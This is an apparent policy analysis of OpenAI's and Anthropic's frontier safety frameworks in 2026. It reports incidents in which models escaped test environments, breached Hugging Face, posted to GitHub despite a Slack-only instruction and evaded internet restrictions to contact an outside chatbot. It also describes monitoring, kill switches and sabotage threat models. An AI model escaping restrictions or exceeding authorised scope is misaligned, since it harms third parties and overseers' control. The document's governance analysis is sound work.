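Before it disclosed the intrusion, OpenAI had paused internal use of a model designed to work alone for long periods, because the model kept looking for ways around its restrictions. NDTV Profit's *AI Breaking Free?* reports that earlier models had stopped and gone back to the user when they met such an obstacle. This one posted on public pages of the code-sharing site GitHub, although its instructions allowed it to use only the messaging service Slack. OpenAI fixed the weaknesses it had found and resumed limited internal use. No capability threshold triggered the pause. Acting on the model's behaviour was sensible, but an outsider could not have predicted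 from the framework how much misbehaviour would lead to a pause.

Hubinger's argument for relying on capability evaluations applies only to models too weak to do great damage. Once a model can break out of its test environment and attack real companies, the developer also needs evidence about how the model behaves.

OpenAI's framework does mention conduct. Two of its research categories, areas that OpenAI studies without setting a High or Critical level, concern a model's "ability and propensity" to underperform deliberately in tests or to undermine its safeguards. If OpenAI finds that a model at the High level tends to undermine safeguards, it must account for this when it argues that those safeguards are adequate. The framework does not set a rate of bad behaviour at which training or testing must stop.

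Choosing such a rate would be difficult because a company needs to know why the behaviour occurs. The Decoder reports that METR has called for independent investigations of incidents like this one, to determine whether particular training runs had rewarded the behaviour and whether the planned fixes would remove the cause. METR accepts that a full investigation could take weeks or months. Astra's contrasting results in OpenAI's and UK AISI's tests suggest that a lower rate of bad behaviour in the next round of tests would not show that the cause had gone.

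### Five criteria for tracking a danger

OpenAI defines High and Critical levels for its tracked categories and tests for them before every covered deployment. In 2025 it set five criteria for deciding which abilities to track. The table applies each criterion to the July intrusion.

| Criterion | What it requires | The July intrusion |
|---|---|---|
| Plausible | A causal path from the ability to severe harm | Met; the agents completed an early part of such a path |
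| Measurable | Tests that closely track the potential for the harm | Partly met; tests can measure the ability to escape, but not how often a model will use it |
| Severe | Thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage | Not met by this event, though a similar attack on critical infrastructure might meet it |
| Net new | An outcome that nobody could achieve with the tools of 2021 | Unclear; human hackers break into companies, but they are a different attacker |
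| Instantaneous or irremediable | Harm that people feel at once or cannot put right | Probably not met; Hugging Face detected and contained the intrusion |

The event clearly doesn't meet the severity criterion, and it probably doesn't meet the last one either. OpenAI wrote the criteria to select categories of ability, not to grade incidents, so this doesn't make them wrong. But a policy built around severe harm gives a company little guidance on what to do after a small harm that shows how a severe one could happen.

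The criteria give a different result when applied to the underlying ability. OpenAI lists long-range autonomy as a research category and defines it as a model's ability to carry out a long series of actions, sufficient for a serious threat such as a cyberattack, without human direction. The July intrusion came close to fitting that description. OpenAI had left long-range autonomy out of its tracked categories because its account of the threat was not mature enough. It now has a real case to study, which strengthens the argument for tracking this ability.

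Cybersecurity is already a tracked category and arguably covers the same harm. OpenAI's framework also requires a separate report on safeguards against misalignment when a model is High in any tracked category, so a research category has some practical effect. But long-range autonomy has no level of its own at which OpenAI must act. OpenAI planned to consider milestones for internal and external use as the category matured.

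The same revision removed persuasion from the framework. OpenAI said that the risks of persuasion did not fit its definition of severe harm and that many of them needed society-wide solutions. It said it would handle them through its Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave, by restricting the use of its products for political campaigning and lobbying, and by investigating influence operations. This is a reasonable way to deal with propaganda, whose effects are usually gradual and hard to attribute, but it means that no level of persuasive ability requires OpenAI to strengthen its safeguards.

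Persuasion can also be one step in a different kind of harm. METR listed winning human supporters "via persuasion or coercion" among the things an agent might attempt inside an AI company. OpenAI's framework still covers this use of persuasion, but only in the research category of long-range autonomy, whose definition includes successfully deceiving people during an attack. Google DeepMind, by contrast, includes harmful manipulation among the dangers it tests for.

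The fifth criterion may also exclude harm that builds up slowly. Transformer describes a model that subtly distorts the research of the company using it, for example by hiding inconvenient results. The damage would not be immediate, so the risk would qualify only if the damage could not be repaired. That would depend largely on how soon someone noticed it.

### What OpenAI changed

Immediately after the intrusion, OpenAI stopped frontier models in its research systems from doing work that involved running code or using tools that could reach the internet. It then decided job by job what could resume. On 18 August it announced that it had also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment. Its largest planned run was still on hold.

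OpenAI introduced stricter isolation for any job that runs model-written code, and designed its network so that one breach would not be enough to reach the internet. It required monitoring of all reinforcement learning and evaluations with tools for models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. Detectors check the model's internal activity as it writes and pass anything suspicious to more powerful automated investigators. If staff cannot establish within 30 minutes that one of the most serious alerts is false, they are expected to pause the work. OpenAI estimated that monitoring added about 20% to the computing power used by the monitored models, which gives a company a reason to monitor less if no rule prevents it.

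OpenAI replayed its records of the July intrusion through the new system. The system raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents escaped and more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face, according to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*. The result is encouraging, but it is weaker evidence than a test on an unfamiliar attack would be, because OpenAI built the system after learning what had happened. The system also helps only if someone acts on its alerts, and nobody acted on the alert of 27 June.

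In a second incident, on 20 September, a research model in training found a way around its internet restrictions and contacted an outside chatbot. The monitor flagged this within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later. OpenAI expected the run to stop automatically, but it didn't, and staff were unsure whether it should have. Someone shut it down by hand about two and a half hours later, according to NDTV's *OpenAI Builds A 'Kill Switch' To Stop Risky AI Model Work*. If the alert belonged to the most serious class, which seems right for a model reaching the live internet, OpenAI far exceeded its own 30-minute limit. In both June and September, it detected the problem quickly but failed to stop the work in time.

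ITHome's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* reports that OpenAI halted training and evaluation of its most capable models for 11 days after the September incident. In November it introduced Control Room, a central system that can cut off a research job's access to a model within 35 seconds of an instruction to stop, without the job's cooperation. If Control Room fails, no job can get further output. The system fixes the mechanical fault of September, but it would not have helped in June, when the staff decided to let the evaluation continue.

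Each research job in which a model acts as an agent must now also have an approved safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the work is safe enough in its setting. *Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026) describes how Control Room gives each job an identifier and checks that the job is still authorised before the model produces anything. The value of requiring a safety case depends on who approves it and what evidence they demand. A good safety case for the July tests would have had to explain why the isolation would hold against models that rarely refused requests and were skilled at hacking.

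OpenAI also held back a finished model, GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Reuters (2026), in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, says that the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests. Delaying a product because of how it behaved in tests is better evidence of a working safety process than a promise would be, although OpenAI hasn't said publicly how reliable the model would have to become.

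On 18 November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) set out the new arrangements for three stages: research, internal deployment and external deployment. A model needs a safety review before it moves to the next stage. During training, OpenAI relies mostly on isolation and monitoring because it cannot yet trust the model's alignment. As the model gains wider access, OpenAI relies more on alignment and on controls built into its products. The table compares this account with what the 2025 framework required of a model with High cybersecurity capability.

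| Stage | 2025 framework | Practice by November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Training | Strong security controls | No live internet for frontier training, plus monitoring and safety cases for work with agents |
| Testing | The same controls, using a version that rarely refuses | Isolation and monitoring, with safety cases for tests of agents |
| Internal use | Safeguards against misalignment if use is large-scale | A safety review first, and monitoring of all internal deployments that use tools |
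| External release | Safeguards against misuse | A safety review first, and monitoring in most settings |

The new practice covers the stages before release much better. OpenAI also has teams of its strongest models try to escape the research environment, which tests the barriers against the abilities they must contain.

### The missing rewrite

In August, OpenAI promised to revise the Preparedness Framework to bring these safeguards together across training and deployment. It does not appear to have published the revision by the end of November, and the latest public version still seems to be from April 2025.

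In that version, OpenAI said it expected to update the framework before any of its models reached a Critical level. It then rated Astra Critical, apparently without publishing an update. OpenAI had not promised an update, so this is not a clear breach. But the framework lists security controls only for High models and leaves the Critical standard for later, so it gives outsiders no standard for judging the protections OpenAI used for Astra.

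The November account does not fill that gap, because it describes OpenAI's practice and is not part of the framework. For an assessor, OpenAI's safety practice has improved more than its policy. The account's wording on oversight is also cautious, since decisions "may be reviewed" with the Safety Advisory Group. If OpenAI put the same rules into the framework, later changes to them would also go through the framework's own procedure, in which the group reviews each proposal and makes a recommendation.

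### Models used inside Anthropic

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) covers conduct more directly. One threshold concerns misaligned AI systems that people rely on heavily and that have extensive access to sensitive assets. Such a system meets the threshold if it could plausibly carry out sabotage that permanently and substantially raises the odds of a later global catastrophe. Anthropic expects the threshold to apply first to models used widely inside AI companies, because those models could influence their successors' training or distort evidence about their own safety. The threshold covers the slow sabotage that OpenAI's fifth criterion might exclude.

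Anthropic's policy also has no threshold for cyberattacks. It has two for chemical and biological weapons, one for misaligned systems and one for automated research. A model as good at hacking as Astra would not cross any of these on that basis alone. The July intrusion would probably not have met the misalignment threshold either, because breaking into one company falls far short of raising the odds of a global catastrophe.

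Anthropic publishes a risk report every three to six months. Each report must cover Anthropic's public models and any internal models that could pose significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research than the models in earlier reports. These include any internal model that Anthropic uses for large-scale, fully autonomous research. If Anthropic identifies a model that poses significantly greater risks of these kinds than those it has already analysed publicly, it must publish an analysis within 30 days.

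The 30 days start when Anthropic determines that the model poses significantly more risk, not when its staff start using the model. If staff start using it on 1 March and the company makes that determination on 1 May, the analysis is due on 31 May, after three months of use. A deadline of this kind is still useful. Transformer estimates that OpenAI took at least ten weeks to disclose that its long-running model had posted on GitHub without permission.

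The policy's rules for internal models mostly require Anthropic to analyse and disclose risks. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer approves relevant decisions about development and deployment, and later risk reports must discuss whether decisions to use these models internally still look reasonable. But the policy does not list safeguards that must be in place before internal use begins. It also does not define "internally deployed", so a model that is only being tested might not count. OpenAI's framework has the same ambiguity, but it imposes firmer duties before large-scale internal use. Anthropic's policy gives the public a better chance of hearing about a risky internal model.

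Anthropic uses separate documents to address legal requirements that differ from its policy. Nathan Calvin, an AI safety advocate, criticised one of these, its frontier compliance framework, as a weaker alternative with "no binding provisions whatsoever on internal deployments". A regulator may be able to enforce what a company writes to comply with a law, whereas Anthropic describes version 3.4 of its policy as voluntary. If the rules for internal use appear only in the voluntary policy, Anthropic can relax them with less risk of a penalty.

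In a long public reply to Calvin, Amodei defended both the compliance framework and the changes to the responsible scaling policy as necessary for flexibility, according to thezvi. Flexibility is a good reason not to specify particular security tools in a legal document, since they may soon be out of date, but it is a weaker reason to avoid every binding rule. Anthropic could promise to complete a risk assessment before any large-scale internal use and still choose the tests and safeguards itself.

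OpenAI also has a separate document for legal compliance, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, which it published in May 2026. This leaves the Preparedness Framework to cover internal practices that go beyond current legal requirements. The distinction Calvin objected to is therefore not unique to Anthropic, and an assessor of either company has to check which document contains a rule as well as whether the rule exists.

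## Anthropic's 2026 rewrite of its commitments

Even a rule in the right document protects nobody if the company can delete it. Anthropic's board can change the company's responsible scaling policy after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that also receives Anthropic's risk assessments. In February 2026, Anthropic used this power to remove its best-known promise, to hold back dangerous models until its safeguards were good enough.

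### Versions 2.2 and 3.0 compared

In version 2.2, from May 2025, Anthropic set out what it would do if a model needed ASL-3 safeguards that were not ready. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who runs the policy, could approve interim measures that gave the same level of assurance, such as blocking some of the model's answers or moving its weights to an isolated network. If no such measures were possible, Anthropic would withdraw the model from customers, or delete the weights if it could not secure them. It would also pause training of any model at least as capable until the required security was in place.

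Version 3.0 dropped this sequence and separated what Anthropic plans to do from what it thinks the whole industry should do.

| | Version 2.2 (May 2025) | Version 3 (from February 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| If safeguards are not ready | Interim measures of equal strength; failing that, withdraw the model or delete its weights, and pause training of equally capable ones | Report the gap; a duty to delay applies only in certain scenarios involving competitors |
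| Promised unilaterally | No training or deployment of models capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that keep risk acceptable | ASL-3 protections or better, a list of security and alignment plans, and regular reports |
| Recommended to the industry | The safeguards Anthropic required of itself | A more demanding set that Anthropic does not promise to meet alone |
| Published | Summaries of test and safeguard reports when a model came out | A safety roadmap, and risk reports every three to six months that also cover some internal models |

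The biggest gain for outsiders is in what Anthropic publishes. Under version 2.2, if Anthropic kept a model in-house, it expected to share the test details with the US government but not the public. A risk report now has to discuss whether Anthropic thinks it has crossed each threshold and, where relevant, whether it meets its own recommendations for the industry, so readers should be able to learn from the company itself if it falls short of them.

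Anthropic also dropped some smaller promises. It had promised to notify the US government when a model needed more than ASL-2 protection, and to rehearse emergencies, including a pause in training. It had also promised to keep assessing models' ability to carry out cyberattacks, for which it had set no threshold.

Anthropic revised version 3 four times in under five months. Version 3.4, which took effect on 8 July 2026, appears to be the latest revision as of the end of November.

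### Anthropic's reasons

Anthropic explained the rewrite by comparing its 2023 hopes with what had happened. It had hoped the policy would push its own staff to build safeguards, and the policy did. It had hoped other companies would adopt similar policies, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind did so within months. It had also expected that crossing a threshold would help persuade governments and competitors to act, but this mostly did not happen.

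Anthropic blamed the failure partly on ambiguous evidence about risk. Its models now pass most of the quick biology tests, so it can't argue strongly that the risk is low, but passing them doesn't establish that the risk is high. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial, but the results were still ambiguous, and more powerful models were available by the time it finished. Governments had also turned towards competitiveness and economic growth.

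Anthropic also doubted that it could meet the higher safety levels alone. RAND, a research organisation, has defined five levels of security for model weights. The highest, SL5, is meant to stop top-priority operations by the most capable state hackers. RAND considers SL5 "currently not possible" and says that achieving it will probably require help from the national security community. Anthropic could have defined its higher levels to be easy to meet, but thought this would go against the purpose of the policy.

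Anthropic's main argument, as stated in version 3.4, is that if one developer paused while others went ahead without strong safeguards, the least careful developers would set the pace and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic adds that this has not happened yet but seems likely enough to prepare for.

Ambiguous tests and the difficulty of SL5 security are weaker grounds for dropping the promise to pause, because both depend on the argument about competition. Ambiguous tests had not stopped Anthropic from acting under the old policy, which required it to apply the safeguards whenever it could not rule out a threshold. The ambiguity made it hard to convince others, which matters only if acting alone is useless or harmful. SL5 security is difficult to achieve, but that does not show that a company should build models that need it.

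A made-up calculation shows what that argument turns on. Suppose that a careful developer has a 60% chance of building the most powerful models and a careless one has a 40% chance. The risk of catastrophe is 5% if the careful developer leads and 10% if the careless one does. The overall risk is then

0.6 × 5% + 0.4 × 10% = 7%

If the careful developer pauses, the careless one leads for certain and the risk rises to 10%. But a pause might also alarm governments enough that they impose strong safeguards on everyone, cutting the risk to 2%. If the chance of this is *p*, the pause lowers the overall risk when

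2*p* + 10(1 − *p*) < 7

which requires *p* to be more than 37.5%. Someone who thinks that a pause would probably move governments should want the old promise back, and someone who thinks it would achieve nothing should not. Anthropic's evidence on this is that governments did little when it activated ASL-3. That was a much weaker signal than a leading company halting its own training.

### Clauses about competitors

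In a footnote to version 2.2 of the old policy, Anthropic had already said that it might lower its required safeguards if another developer passed a threshold, or was about to, without equivalent protection and so put the world at serious risk. Anthropic's own contribution to the risk would then be small. If it lowered its safeguards, it would have to acknowledge the overall risk, including the risk from its own models, and invest heavily in making the case for regulation to the US government.

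OpenAI's 2025 framework has a similar clause, under which OpenAI may adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI said it would first confirm that the risks had really changed, announce the adjustment publicly, check that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its own safeguards stronger than the rival's. This clause is tighter than Anthropic's footnote in two ways. It requires a release, which is public, whereas Anthropic's footnote could apply when a rival was only about to reach a threshold, which only an insider may know. It also sets a minimum for OpenAI's own safeguards, which Anthropic's footnote did not do.

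Both clauses keep the strict rule as the default and suspend it when a rival misbehaves. Version 3 reverses this by requiring delay only under certain conditions among competitors. Appendix A, present since version 3.0, contains three scenarios. In the table, "highly capable" means that a model crosses the threshold for automated AI research.

| Scenario | Evidence required | What Anthropic must do |
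|---|---|---|
| Anthropic leads | It has a highly capable model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one | Require a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, and delay as needed until it no longer believes it has a significant lead |
| Competitors are careful | Strong evidence that all competitors with such models, or about to have them, can make strong arguments that the risk is contained | Match or exceed their overall level of protection, and delay until it can |
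| A competitor improves a safeguard | Strong evidence that the measure significantly reduces an important risk and would cost Anthropic no more than it cost the competitor | Make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily delay |

In the first scenario, the delay can't outlast the lead. If Anthropic is three months ahead and the safeguards need a year, it may resume after about three months with the work unfinished. The second scenario requires *all* the relevant competitors to be careful, so one careless competitor releases Anthropic from the duty. If there were four, each with an independent 80% chance of being careful enough, the chance that all four were would be 0.8⁴ ≈ 41%. Anthropic would also need strong evidence about each one.

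Zvi Mowshowitz, who blogs as thezvi, points out that the appendix omits the situation he considers most likely, in which Anthropic has no significant lead and a strong competitor has worse safeguards. He presumes that Anthropic would then proceed as long as it thought its own protections were sufficiently better than the competitor's.

The burden of proof has also moved. Version 2.2 required Anthropic to add safeguards when it was uncertain about a model, whereas Appendix A releases it from the duty to delay when it is uncertain about competitors. Anthropic admits that it will often lack the information to tell whether a scenario applies. Since version 3.1, the policy has also stated that Anthropic may pause in other circumstances, though this was never forbidden, and it now adds that the company would "strongly consider" doing so to make its models safer.

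### Marginal risk

If the risk from AI across the industry is high, Anthropic may still justify going ahead by citing its marginal risk, meaning the risk it adds to that already posed by other developers' models. It must then publish how its models and safeguards compare with its competitors', how much the comparison affected its decision, what benefits it expects from continuing, and what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation. If the argument plays a major role in a decision, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must both approve the risk report.

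These are real constraints, because anyone can check whether a report covers the four subjects, and people other than the chief executive get a veto. Anthropic also promises to acknowledge when a model poses a significant risk in absolute terms, even if it adds little to the risk that already exists. Without that promise, a company could call a dangerous model low-risk because its rivals' models were just as dangerous.

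The marginal-risk argument has a flaw when several companies use it. Suppose an attacker needs only one poorly protected model, and two companies each sell one. The chance of an attack is 10%, and it would stay at 10% if either company withdrew its model, because the attacker would use the other. Each company can truthfully say that its marginal risk is zero, even though together they are responsible for the full 10% risk. Only a rule that binds both companies would remove the danger, which is why the requirement to lobby for regulation matters.

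Marginal risk also depends on which company reaches a dangerous ability first. No other model poses that risk yet, so the first company's marginal risk is the whole risk. Under the old footnote, that company would have been bound by its commitments unless a rival was close behind. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thezvi writes that Anthropic is now willing to cross a threshold first, even if the risk it adds is not small.

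### Karnofsky's defence

Holden Karnofsky helped METR develop the idea of responsible scaling policies in 2023. He joined Anthropic full-time in January 2025 and led the rewrite. His personal defence of it, *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (Karnofsky, 2026), is more candid than the official one. He thought the old policy had started to do harm, so he did not see the change as a sad necessity.

Karnofsky credits the old policy with a partial success. Protecting a model against jailbreaks involves many departments, which have to run the filters, pay for them, handle complaints from blocked customers and decide who gets an exemption. He believes Anthropic would not have coordinated this work without a public target that everyone knew the leadership supported. The target was demanding but proved achievable, though he is unsure whether it was worth all the effort.

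Staff generally understood the next safety level to require protection against theft by states, and the leadership thought there was a reasonable chance that models would need it within two years. Karnofsky saw no plausible way to meet this requirement in time except pausing development, perhaps for years, or slowing it just as severely. The goal was so far off that it stopped motivating people. They could gamble on long shots, or make ordinary improvements and hope that the requirement would not apply soon. Karnofsky compares this to running a 5K, where he runs faster if he aims for a personal record than if he aims for a world record.

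Karnofsky also worries that strict rules misdirect effort. Anthropic worked hard to limit how fast data could leave its network, to make the weights harder to steal. He thinks this was a reasonable bet, but that the focus on weights may have led the company to neglect many duller improvements that would have protected it against a wider range of attacks.

His most important claim for an assessor is that under the old policy he felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to declare that the models lacked the relevant abilities or that the safeguards were on track. If Anthropic found through testing that a model had crossed one of the higher thresholds, it would have to pause or slow down alone, at enormous cost and, he thought, with little public benefit. He does not think the company made unreasonable judgments, but he wanted to remove the pressure.

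Two of Anthropic's later decisions give mixed evidence on whether the rewrite removed the incentive to reach a favourable verdict. In November the company announced that it had met the research threshold, which now leads mostly to plans and reports. It might have been slower to announce this if doing so had obliged it to stop. In June, however, it had judged Mythos 5, a borderline case, to be below the higher biological threshold, even though crossing that threshold would not have required a pause under the new policy either. A company can still have commercial and reputational reasons to reach a favourable verdict without a formal penalty.

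Karnofsky rejects the idea that Anthropic should have kept the old text until it had to invoke the exception. He expected invoking it to draw no reaction, rather than the useful public alarm some people imagine, because Anthropic still could not prove that its models were dangerous. He also expected other companies to learn that they could drop such promises when inconvenient. In the political climate of early 2026, he thought a unilateral pause would make Anthropic look "deluded and over-alarmist" and help its rivals raise money and recruit. He allows that a pause could be right in future, and has a private document on when, but he doubts that anyone can state the conditions well enough in advance to promise one.

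He also concedes that the new text doesn't force any company to write a good roadmap or risk report. He hopes outsiders will compare the documents and put pressure on companies with poor ones. Much of what a rule used to enforce now depends on these outside readers.

### The people who relied on the promise

The critics complained that Anthropic had encouraged people to believe its promise to pause and had then withdrawn it. They mostly did not ask Anthropic to pause just because it had once said it would.

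Readers made this case at length in LessWrong comments on *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. One said Anthropic employees had told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company like Ulysses tied to the mast, and that he should hold Anthropic to it. Another wrote that people had made career decisions based on the promise. They had expected the company to adjust its safeguards as it learned more, but few would have predicted that it would remove the if-then structure altogether.

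Karnofsky replied that people should expect new kinds of risk management to change drastically, and that his writing had always mentioned exceptions for reckless rivals. He guessed that the claims about reliance had some truth to them, but was surprised by how few specifics he had seen about who promised what to whom. It is fair to ask for that evidence, but private conversations leave few records, and he accepts that the old policy easily gave the impression of a binding promise and that Anthropic is responsible for this.

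The argument then moved to what a commitment is. A defender of the original policy said it had clearly stated when Anthropic would pause, and that whether the company might later change those conditions was a separate question. A critic answered that nobody has committed to anything if they can change it at will. Both have a point. The written conditions let outsiders see what Anthropic considered dangerous and notice when it changed its mind. But anyone deciding whether to work there needed to know what the company would do when the conditions were met, and that depended on whether its leaders still agreed with the policy.

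Mowshowitz thinks that Anthropic broke important promises, making it harder to trust the company and harder for AI developers and governments to trust each other. He also thinks it was right to say so in advance, which shows more integrity than quietly changing the text just before a release. In his view, breaking a promise does harm even when the decision is good, because people need to be able to rely on the next one. GovAI, a research centre for AI governance, took a similarly mixed view in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. It preferred honesty about constraints to promises that a company won't keep, but feared that other companies would use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments.

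In a second post, Mowshowitz judged the new text on its own merits. The text's central requirement is a "strong argument" that a model is safe, and Anthropic decides whether its own argument is strong. A company with enough at stake can always find an argument that convinces itself. Mowshowitz points out that even readers who trust Anthropic to make this judgment might not trust OpenAI, Google, Meta or xAI to make it.

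He also objects that nothing in the policy stands between a finished model and its release. This is slightly overstated, because the Responsible Scaling Officer must still approve relevant deployment decisions. The chief executive and the same officer also made the final decision under version 2.2, but they first had to conclude either that the model was safely below the threshold or that the required safeguards were in place. Outside the competitor scenarios, version 3 requires their approval but doesn't specify what they must conclude first.

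Critics used Karnofsky's point about pressure against him. They argued that if Anthropic can't trust itself to measure a model honestly when the result could hurt the company, its experiment in governing itself has failed. Another commenter pointed out that Anthropic's leaders stood to make money when the company sold shares. That doesn't show that their reasoning is wrong, but their interests have more influence under a policy that relies on their judgement than under one with fixed rules.

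### The delay of November 2026

On 30 November, nine months after it gave up the promise to pause, Anthropic said it was slowing down. *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January, moves 100 staff to safety work* (Mathur) reports that the company had moved pretraining of its next frontier model from November to January. Anthropic had raised the standard it wanted to meet before training, and Amodei said that no actual or suspected security incident had prompted the delay.

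Dozens of technical employees had already moved from building models to safety and security, and more than 100 others were following, including some senior team leaders. Anthropic had also set up restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models and had found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. That many issues suggests Karnofsky had been right about the neglected, duller side of security, although Amodei said the number was typical of what AI tools were finding across the industry.

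The policy probably did not require any of this. Anthropic had said it met the research threshold because of models it expected to build, so the first half of the "Anthropic leads" scenario may have applied. But the scenario also required clear evidence that no competitor was close, and Amodei described the leading US companies as often only a few months apart. Anthropic also could not easily have shown that every competitor had catastrophic risk under control, given that year's Hugging Face intrusion.

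The delay is therefore evidence against the cynical reading that Anthropic dropped the promise so that it would never have to slow down. It also slightly weakens the argument about competition. If the gap to the nearest rival is three months, a six-week delay uses up nearly half of it, and Anthropic accepted that loss while its rivals were free to continue. Since Anthropic was able to delay for six weeks on its own, it could have promised to do so.

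Anthropic appears willing to accept a much longer wait if other companies have to accept it too. Mathur reports that Amodei proposed a legal waiting period of 60 to 90 days before a much more capable model may help with research on its successors, about four to six times as long as the 14 days in Anthropic's own experiment. This matches the policy's division between plans for the company and recommendations for the industry. Amodei says Anthropic hopes its example will lead other companies to raise their standards, and that this works best when Anthropic is in the lead, although being in the lead also speeds up the field.

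Version 2.2 would probably have required more than a delay of at least six weeks. It required, at a minimum, security against theft by states for a model that dramatically accelerated AI research. In June, Anthropic had admitted that a determined state might well get past its protections. If it had reached the old threshold with that security, the old text pointed to a pause until the safeguards were ready, with no end date, unless the company used the footnote about rivals. The comparison is rough because the two versions define the threshold differently.

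Voluntary restraint also leaves a one-sided record. Outsiders hear about the delay that Anthropic chose to announce, but not about any occasions when its staff proposed one and the leadership refused. If a rule had required a delay under a stated condition, they could have looked for cases in which the condition was met and Anthropic did not delay. The announcement of 30 November shows that Anthropic's present leadership will give up some time for safety when it has time to spare. It is much weaker evidence of what the company would do if a rival were about to overtake it, or under different leaders. Amodei himself says that voluntary commitments are not enough, since one company that ignores them can put everyone at risk.

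### Precision against flexibility

Precise rules can be hard to justify, as Anthropic's earlier revisions show. The sixfold safety margin was the most exact promise in version 1.0 of the policy, but Anthropic was not confident that six was the right figure and removed the margin 13 months later in version 2.0.

A precise rule makes it easy to see when a company weakens it. Version 2.2 listed the attackers that ASL-3 security had to stop, and Anthropic removed sophisticated insiders from that list in the same month that it activated ASL-3. Anthropic argued that these few employees hardly affected the risk, and readers could judge that argument. If the rule had required only a "strong argument" that the weights were safe, Anthropic could have excluded insiders without changing the text.

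The rule that worked best specified the result and left the method open. For ASL-3, red-teamers had to show that realistic attackers were highly unlikely to consistently get dangerous help from a public model. Anthropic did not specify the technology in advance, and its researchers developed new filters that provided much of the protection. Karnofsky's defence is persuasive against rules that prescribe a particular tool or a standard nobody can reach, but it is weaker against a rule like this one, which he counts as a partial success.

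Version 3 still contains precise rules, but most of them are about disclosing information, such as the deadlines for risk reports and the requirement to show each full report to at least 200 employees. An outsider can tell when a report is late, but Anthropic breaks no rule if it publishes a report on time that honestly describes inadequate safeguards.

Karnofsky denies that Anthropic can revise the policy whenever it likes, citing the year he spent getting version 3.0 through. The smaller revisions met less resistance. Anthropic changed the threshold for new biological weapons 14 days before it published its verdict on Mythos 5. The policy allows the company to publish a new version on the day that version takes effect.

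A notice period would keep some of the benefits of both kinds of rule. If Anthropic had to give 90 days' notice before weakening a rule, it could still correct a bad one, and employees, customers and governments could object before the change took effect. Anthropic would have had to judge Mythos 5 by the April wording. But a company that discovered that a rule was harmful would have to follow it for three more months, or break it openly and explain why.

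## Outside review of Anthropic's risk reports

Much of the evidence an outsider would want about Anthropic's decisions is private. Since 2025 the company has shown some of it to METR, so we can see how much easier it is to judge a policy with inside access. METR learned things that readers of the public documents could not have known, including that Anthropic's public account of its research speed was more confident than its private one. But the private evidence was often ambiguous too, and the public had to rely on METR's description of it.

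### What a risk report must contain

Anthropic tried out the format before its policy required it. In *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) considered whether the company's models might autonomously take harmful actions that contribute to a later catastrophe, and judged the risk very low but not negligible. Anthropic published the report with two reviews, one by METR and an internal one co-written by Evan Hubinger.

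Under version 3.4 of its policy, Anthropic has to explain in each risk report how it chose which dangers to assess and how each could lead to harm. It must also give its evidence about every model covered, describe the safeguards and discuss how well they work. It then estimates the risk each danger still poses with those safeguards in place, assesses the overall risk, and explains whether the benefits justify it. A risk report therefore requires the company to defend its decision to go ahead, while a system card mostly describes a model.

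The reports also create a record for checking later reports. If Anthropic describes a safeguard, it must either follow that description or track and report noteworthy departures from it. It must also acknowledge any safety roadmap goals it missed.

Anthropic published its second report on 14 August 2026, covering the period up to 15 July. It ran to 186 pages and contained some embarrassing material. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the filters had been off for eleven months. thezvi had been sceptical of risk reports but changed his mind because Anthropic disclosed so much voluntarily. He added that this assumes the company was not leaving out the worst.

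### When outside review is compulsory

Anthropic must get an outside review of a risk report only if the report covers a "highly capable" model and is "significantly redacted". A model is highly capable if Anthropic concludes that it is over the threshold for automated AI research. A report is significantly redacted if the public version leaves out something so important that a reader could not meaningfully decide whether to agree with the conclusions. The chief executive, the Responsible Scaling Officer, the board or the Long-Term Benefit Trust can each make that finding. Since April 2026, the trust has also been able to request a review of any report, but that review may be private.

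The first condition became awkward in November, when Anthropic declared the research threshold met because of models it expected to build, as Zinner reported. The review rule applies only when a model itself crosses the threshold. Anthropic could therefore say that it has met the threshold but has no highly capable models, in which case even a heavily redacted report would not need an outside reviewer.

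Another part of the policy, however, suggests that external review is compulsory. In its table of plans for companies over the research threshold, Anthropic lists risk reports "subject to external review", with no mention of redactions. But according to a footnote, the table only summarises commitments made elsewhere. The next report, due by mid-February 2027, will show which reading Anthropic adopts. Anthropic could settle the matter sooner by announcing that the review is compulsory.

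### What the reviewer does

A reviewer has to address whether the report contains enough information, how strong its reasoning is, which key claims the reviewer disagrees with and why, and what would reduce the risk further. The reviewer also judges the redactions, including whether Anthropic's stated reasons for them are good and whether any of the hidden material bears on the reviewer's disagreements.

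This remit covers the quality of the argument, which the yearly check of procedural compliance does not. For the yearly check, Anthropic hires a third party to assess whether it followed the policy's main procedures, and the policy specifies that the check covers "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes". A report with a terrible argument would pass if it came out on time and went to the right people.

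The rules on conflicts of interest are fairly strict. Neither the reviewing organisation nor the people involved may have a financial interest in Anthropic, and those people may not be related to, living with or in a romantic relationship with anyone there. The same restrictions apply to their superiors. Reviewers should also have reasons to be candid, so Anthropic should not choose a team whose revenue and reputation depend entirely on AI companies continuing to work with it. The Long-Term Benefit Trust has to approve the choice.

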